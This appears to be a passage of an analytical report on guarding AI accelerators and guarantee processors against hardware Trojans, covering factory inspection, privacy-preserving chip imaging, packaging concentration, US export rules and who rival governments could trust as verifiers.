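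Rekhi and colleagues write that attackers can insert Trojans only in the stages before packaging. That is reasonable for a chip with one die, but an assembler can put a malicious die or interposer into a package with several dies. NIST plans to extend the analysis to such packages. The number of possible conspiracies will grow quickly with the number of companies involved, since 3 companies can form 3 pairs and 10 can form 45.

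### Watching the factory

*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes how an international body might oversee production of the guarantee processors in sealed enclosures. Manufacturing machines could be locked to the approved design, and changing it would require permission from the body's representative. Inspectors and cameras would watch the work. Laboratories would image finished chips in detail, and outside researchers would receive randomly chosen samples to attack.

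To plant a backdoor, insiders would have to tamper with production machines unnoticed, put the backdoor into particular batches, and rig the random selection so that those batches went to a testing laboratory they controlled. Even then, the final round of sampling and imaging might catch the change.

These make five steps, including control of the laboratory. If each has a 30 per cent chance of success, independent of the others, the whole plan succeeds about once in 400 attempts (0.3⁵ = 0.24 per cent). But if one compromised computer system runs the machines, tracks the batches and makes the random selection, the first three steps become one, and the chance of success rises 11-fold to 2.7 per cent. The overseers should therefore run the random selection on their own equipment, separate from the factory's computers.

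Locking machines to one design would be much harder for an accelerator than for a guarantee processor. A simple chip could have its own production line using an older process. A leading foundry makes accelerators on extremely expensive machines that it shares among many customers, and reserving some of those machines for a single design would leave much of their capacity unused.

The cost of inspectors looks manageable by comparison. If two rival countries each kept an inspector around the clock at 20 places in a packaging plant, they would have 40 posts to fill. Each post takes about five people to cover continuously, so the plant would need 200 inspectors. At $200,000 a year each, they would cost $40 million. If the plant made a million accelerators a year, that would add $40 to each, or about 0.13 per cent of a $30,000 price. Production delays or the loss of the plant's trade secrets could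 cost far more.

### Inspecting a chip without revealing its design

A verifier who compares a die with its layout normally sees both. Some researchers are trying to reduce how much companies have to reveal, starting with the software that recognises wires and vias in microscope pictures. This software has to be trained on many pictures, but real pictures of a chip expose its design.

In federated learning, each laboratory trains the model on its own pictures and shares only the resulting changes. *Potentials and Pitfalls of Applying Federated Learning in Hardware Assurance* (2026) found that this improved the model's performance, but that an attacker could still reconstruct sensitive data from those changes.

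The simplest kind of network layer shows why. It turns an input x into an output y = Wx + b, where training adjusts W and b. If L is the error and g = ∂L/∂y, the updates depend on

∂L/∂W = g xᵀ and ∂L/∂b = g

Anyone who sees both can recover x, which may be a microscope picture, exactly by dividing a row of the first by the matching number in the second, provided that number isn't zero. Real image networks are more complicated and usually combine many pictures in each update, so an attacker has to search for pictures that would produce the same changes.

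*Overcoming Data Scarcity and Confidentiality in Hardware Assurance via Synthetic Generation* (2026) describes software that uses a few real microscope pictures to generate artificial ones that look similar but heavily distort the circuit design. A model trained only on the artificial pictures recognised features in real ones very accurately, and did better than a model trained on the small set of real pictures. A company could give the trained model to an outside laboratory with much less risk of revealing its circuit design.

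This helps outsiders build inspection tools, but someone still has to run the tools on real pictures and compare the results with the real layout. A verifier could do that inside a room guarded by both the chip company and the buyer, and leave with only a list of discrepancies. The buyer would then need a way to confirm that the room's computers weren't leaving discrepancies off the list.

Companies could also connect their production records more securely. In *Silicon Provenance*, an article from the chip industry's trade association, SEMI, an AMD speaker named Jayanna recommends independent audits, along with digital signatures or hashes that link design files, manufacturing records and finished chips. A dishonest foundry could still add a Trojan and sign consistent records, so the article goes too far in suggesting that such links prevent Trojans from being inserted. The signatures would,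 however, help investigators prove who had approved a false record.

### Moving the work or certifying the packager

A government can avoid some of these negotiations by bringing packaging to a country it trusts. It can screen the workers there, inspect the plant and prosecute anyone who tampers with a chip. Fewer half-finished packages would also cross borders.

Advanced packaging is difficult to relocate. When TSMC produced its first wafer of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona in October 2025, the dies still had to go to Taiwan for packaging. That month, the American packaging and test contractor Amkor announced it would invest $7 billion in an Arizona packaging site, with production planned for early 2028. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) finds no current alternative to TSMC's CoWoS with comparable scale or yield.

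This concentration has advantages for an international agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* proposes tracking every relevant chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a controlled data centre, and halting production at any factory where tracking is impossible. Inspectors could track chips more easily through a handful of packaging plants than through dozens. National programmes to build more plants could therefore reassure the countries that run them but make international tracking harder.

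The United States has also given packaging companies a role in export control. In January 2025, the Commerce Department issued a rule to stop customers from ordering AI chips under false pretences, after dies that TSMC had made for another company were found in Huawei's AI processors. As issued, the rule presumes that a logic die made with a 16-nanometre or more advanced process is meant for a restricted AI chip. One way to overcome the presumption is for an approved OSAT to package the die and confirm that the finished package contains fewer than 30 billion transistors. The department left this rule in place when it announced in May 2025 that it was abandoning the AI Diffusion Rule.

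The OSAT estimates the number of transistors by multiplying the area of each die by the transistor density of the manufacturing process and adding up the results. At 100 million transistors per square millimetre, two dies of 120 square millimetres each would count as 24 billion transistors and pass, while two of 200 square millimetres each would count as 40 billion and fail. This is a practical way to expose a customer who describes an AI accelerator as a phone chip. It can't reveal sabotage, because a Trojan built in place of filler cells changes neither the area nor the process.

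The rule doesn't cover resale of finished accelerators either. AsiaOne's *Military-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show* (2026) reports that a university with deep ties to the Chinese military bought the chips in October. Preventing such sales requires control over distributors and buyers. The purchase suggests that some Chinese institutions with military links will accept the risk of hidden functions in Nvidia's chips.

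| Approach | What it could establish | Whom the buyer has to trust | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design review and imaging | The design looks clean and sampled dies match it | The verifier | Later swaps during assembly |
| Inspectors in the factory | Workers used the approved design and parts | The inspectors and their equipment | Trojans already in the design |
| Packaging in a trusted country | Assembly took place under that country's supervision | Its government and the plant's staff | Dies and memory from elsewhere |
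| Confirmation by an approved OSAT | The package is below an export limit | The OSAT | Sabotage of any kind |

### Whose inspectors would a rival accept?

Packaging the chips in Arizona might reassure the US government, but it would make a Chinese buyer more suspicious. Nvidia would worry about exposing its designs to Chinese inspectors, even if their involvement might satisfy the Chinese government, and US export controls restrict the transfer of advanced chip technology to China. A neutral verifier would need staff who understand the most advanced chips, and most people with that knowledge have worked for a company or government with an interest in the result.

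Britain's experience with Huawei suggests that access to a company's secrets is not enough to verify its equipment. From 2010, Huawei ran a centre in Banbury, supervised by British intelligence, that examined its network equipment. In 2018, the centre's oversight board said that it could provide only limited assurance, partly because the centre couldn't confirm that the code it reviewed was the code running in the equipment. Two years later, Britain decided to remove Huawei from its 5G networks, mainly because of new US sanctions on the company's chip supply.

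Rival governments could check each other's results instead of agreeing on a neutral laboratory. If both drew dies at random from the same wafers and imaged them with their own microscopes, neither could hide a change to the mask by corrupting one laboratory. Both would learn a great deal about the chip, however, so this method suits a guarantee processor better than an accelerator. The guarantee processor's makers could publish its whole design without revealing the technology that makes an AI chip fast.
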